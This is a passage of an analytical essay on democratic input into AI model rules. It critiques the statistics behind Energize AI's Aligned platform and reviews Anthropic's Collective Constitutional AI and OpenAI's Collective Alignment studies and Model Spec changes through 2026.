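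Aligned could have borrowed the idea fairly easily. The notebook already calculates a factor for every rater, so it could have used those factors to split raters into two sides and required 80% support on each, provided enough people on both sides had voted.

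## What the 2023 trial found and what AI companies did next

### The trial

Shaotran and colleagues tested Aligned on 680 people, more than the 500 that OpenAI required. Besides the 30 guidelines and the 93% overall support, they reported that the platform "naturally scales" and gave participants confidence and enjoyment.

At least some of the participants probably came from Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in online studies. An optional last step in Energize AI's notebook downloads demographic data on everyone in the company's Prolific studies. The company could therefore have compared support between demographic groups, but neither the paper's abstract nor the notebook includes such a comparison. Both also omit the list of guidelines and the number of failed proposals.

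Both gaps matter. Passing 30 guidelines would show agreement on most things if participants proposed 40, but on very little if they proposed 1,000. Overall support of 93% is also compatible with strong opposition in a small group. If everyone else approved, a group making up a tenth of the raters could have given only 30% support. The scoring method offers some protection against this, but only along the one divide it detects.

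### What the 93% can show

The figure presumably means that, on average, 93% of a guideline's raters marked it helpful. This is high in large part because the platform's code admits only guidelines with at least 80% support, so the average could not have been below 80%. If support for all the proposals had been spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the average would have been 50% for all proposals and 90% for those above the cutoff.

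The test on the guideline intercept can raise the average further. With a hypothetical baseline of 0.43, a guideline would need a little over 86% support to pass, and guidelines spread evenly between that threshold and 100% would average 93%. The headline figure therefore doesn't require an unusual degree of consensus.

Luck also inflates the number. With five ratings, a guideline that 70% of the public would support has a 53% chance of reaching 80% support, and when it does, its recorded support averages 86%. With 50 ratings, the chance falls to about 8%. The usual remedy is to show the accepted guidelines to new raters and report the support from that group, but the notebook has no such step.

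Approving of 30 guidelines one at a time is also different from approving of them together as a constitution. If each guideline has 93% support, the share of people who approve of all 30 could be only about 11% if objections are independent of each other, or 93% if the same 7% object every time. Average support is the same in both cases, and it doesn't show whether two popular guidelines contradict each other.

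Asking people about whole documents is feasible. In *Beyond Preferences* (2026), survey participants compared constitutions produced by two automated methods and overwhelmingly preferred the one from GCAI, a method that draws on the reasons people give for their preferences. Despite this preference, models trained on the two constitutions differed little on benchmarks. The GCAI model did put much more emphasis on ethics, safety and non-discrimination.

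### Scale, enjoyment and changing opinions

The claim about scaling is true of the computation. The notebook's saved run fitted the model in nine seconds on an ordinary processor. (A much larger trial would need some rewriting, because the code builds a table with a cell for every pair of participant and guideline, even though most people rate only some of the guidelines.)

Human attention is harder to scale because new participants also add guidelines to rate. If each participant proposes one guideline and rates ten, the average guideline gets ten ratings, whether 680 people take part or 680,000. More participants therefore don't make each guideline's ratings more reliable unless the platform limits proposals or steers raters toward promising guidelines.

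The reported confidence and enjoyment are plausible. OpenAI found that people who took part in two other grant projects, Collective Dialogues and Deliberation at Scale, became more likely to think the public could help guide AI. But participants in those projects deliberated, and people who sign up for an online study of AI may already be more interested in the subject. Some teams found that their online recruits were optimistic about AI, which could also have raised Aligned's approval ratings. Most of the ten teams also had serious trouble reaching people with poor access to technology.

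Because opinions could shift from one day to the next, OpenAI recommended that a process be thorough enough to capture people's more fundamental values and sensitive or frequent enough to detect real changes. Aligned was better suited to detecting changes, since people could keep rating guidelines and the company could rerun the scoring at any time. However, the notebook gives old and new ratings the same weight, so a guideline that had gone out of favor would keep its place until enough new raters outvoted the old ones. In Collective Dialogues, an average of 85% of participants supported a clause that called for regular updates to the policy.

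Two more of OpenAI's lessons are relevant to Aligned's design. The Inclusive.AI team let people spread voting tokens across many statements and found that people considered voting methods more democratic when they recorded how strongly voters felt. Aligned recorded only "helpful" or not, so a mild dislike counted as much as a deep objection. Some participants in the program were also nervous about using AI to write policy and wanted to know when and how it was used. Aligned used an AI model to reword the proposals.

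### From guidelines to a trained model

There is no evidence that anyone trained or tested a model on Aligned's guidelines. The scoring code ends by sending the list of accepted guidelines to Energize AI's server. In its repository of the grant projects, OpenAI described Aligned as a way of "developing guidelines". By contrast, it described another project, Democratic Fine-Tuning, as producing a map of people's values that developers could use to fine-tune models.

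The ratings don't show how a guideline affects a model's behavior. A guideline such as "be respectful" might win 95% approval and change nothing about a model, or change it in ways that the people who approved it would dislike.

Anthropic's experiment, Collective Constitutional AI, did train a model. Huang and colleagues recruited a representative sample of 1,002 people in the US, but screened out people unfamiliar with the subject because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. The participants proposed principles and voted on one another's, much as on Aligned. The researchers then condensed the results into 75 principles, according to *Alignment as Jurisprudence*. They trained one model on these and another on a standard constitution written by Anthropic.

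The two constitutions shared about half of their values. Huang and colleagues wrote in their summary of the project that the public one emphasized objectivity, impartiality and accessibility more, and tended to describe desired behavior rather than behavior to avoid. The model trained on it showed less bias across nine social dimensions and did equally well on other tasks.

This is much better evidence for public authorship than a high approval rating, because it concerns what the model did. It still doesn't show that the public's *choices* caused the improvement, because the public principles differed from Anthropic's in style as well as content, and positive phrasing may be easier for a model to learn from. The researchers also acknowledged that the process involved many subjective decisions, such as whom to recruit and how to turn the public's statements into training text. *Alignment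 as Jurisprudence* adds that the process was a kind of majority rule, which is the problem Aligned's scoring was meant to solve.

### OpenAI's Collective Alignment team

OpenAI announced a new "Collective Alignment" team when it published the grant results in January 2024. The team would build a system for collecting public views on model behavior and encoding them into OpenAI's models, and would run pilots with the grant teams' prototypes.

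In OpenAI's *Collective Alignment* (2024), a talk posted that April, Teddy Lee, a product manager on the team, said the team was incorporating "a number of the grant prototypes" into development and deployment. Lee described five of the ten projects as examples, but not Aligned. OpenAI may still have chosen to use Aligned. But Lee praised the bridging algorithms of Collective Dialogues, so if OpenAI later used such a method, it would not necessarily have come from Aligned.

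Lee said one of the company's motives was that no small group can be trusted to make the best choices for everyone else. Lee was also frank about more commercial motives. Models that fit local values would attract more paying customers, and models that behaved as people wanted would give legislators less reason to take severe action.

The first documented effect on OpenAI's rules came in February 2025. The company had run pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behavior and proposed rules. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI acknowledged that the studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives but said they had "directly informed some modifications" to the Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave.

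OpenAI published a larger report, *Collective alignment* (2025), that August. It describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the US. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where the ideal response is debatable, ranked four possible responses to each, and explained the ranking. Participants didn't write rules or read the Model Spec. OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same responses by applying the Model Spec.

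The two rankings agreed about 80% of the time. This figure measures how often people's preferences matched one AI model's interpretation of the Model Spec, not how many people approved of the document. If OpenAI counted agreement over pairs of responses, a random ordering would have scored 50%. The model's earlier training had also included data on human preferences, which OpenAI conceded probably influenced its interpretation of the rules. That training may therefore explain part of the agreement.

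The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI turned them into proposed changes in two ways. In one, an AI model looked for patterns, drafted new wording and kept the wording that brought the rankings closer to the public's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and an AI model checked whether the participants' explanations supported them. The researcher was slower but more perceptive, and noticed in one conversation that people would want the model to recognize an indirect sign of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed.

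The proposals then went through OpenAI's internal review, with mixed results:

- **Adopted:** a clarification on political content. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), an AI vendor's summary, the old text allowed "general persuasive political content". The new text allows content for "an unspecified or broad audience", whichever politician or party it concerns. Both versions forbid exploiting the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them.
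- **Deferred:** erotica for consenting adults. Many participants supported it, and OpenAI had already intended to allow it, but the company wanted more research and product work on safeguards first.
- **Refused:** political content tailored to particular people or groups. Many participants favored more of it. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) also reports that OpenAI turned this down because of the risk of large-scale, individualized political targeting.

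OpenAI accepted the proposal that made an existing rule clearer and held back the two that would have loosened its restrictions. Its caution about political targeting is defensible because participants judged responses one at a time, and a single tailored message looks harmless even though ten million would not. Still, the company made the final decision, and it had warned that changes to its highest-level rules were the least likely to succeed.

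Aligned was more democratic than OpenAI's study in that its participants voted on the actual wording of the guidelines, while OpenAI inferred rules from people's rankings and did not check its final proposals with them. OpenAI listed this among the study's limitations, along with the worry that people might not accept the results of such a heavily automated process as legitimate. OpenAI also left disagreement among participants for later research, whereas Aligned had tried to account for it in its scoring.

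The report's description of its method does not mention Aligned, and none of the platform's four creators appears among its contributors or acknowledgments.

### Later steps

OpenAI followed through on some of the changes. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) say the Model Spec of September 12, 2025, included "several other improvements based on public input". The notes on the updates of October and December 2025 and August 2026 don't mention public consultation. Those updates mainly concerned mental health, teenagers and how models handle instructions and false premises.

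In January 2026, the team released a dataset that pairs contested prompts with explicit scoring criteria drawn from the public's values (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, *CoVal*, 2026). A company can use the criteria to see why people preferred one response to another, and scores based on them predicted how people would rank responses outside the data used to build them. Public input in this form could be more useful for training than a list of general guidelines, because each criterion applies to a specific response. The release was a research prototype and included no commitment to train models on the results.

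That March, OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it was still investing in "public feedback mechanisms like collective alignment". In another 2026 post, on training models to have beneficial traits, it wrote that deciding which values AI should ultimately embody "requires societal deliberation and collective input".

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a June 2026 survey, concludes that efforts to democratize AI alignment "do not seem to have been meaningfully adopted", although major AI companies have explored them. This is slightly unfair to OpenAI, which did change its rules after asking the public. But the one adopted change described above was a clarification, and no company has publicly committed to accepting the results of such a process.

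*Living constitutions*, from November 2026, is about "sovereign" models, which countries develop to avoid depending on foreign companies. The paper raises the concern that without constitutions of their own, these models will default to the norms of the leading AI companies. A government could require the developers of its national model to follow a publicly written constitution, whereas Energize AI had no power to require this of OpenAI.
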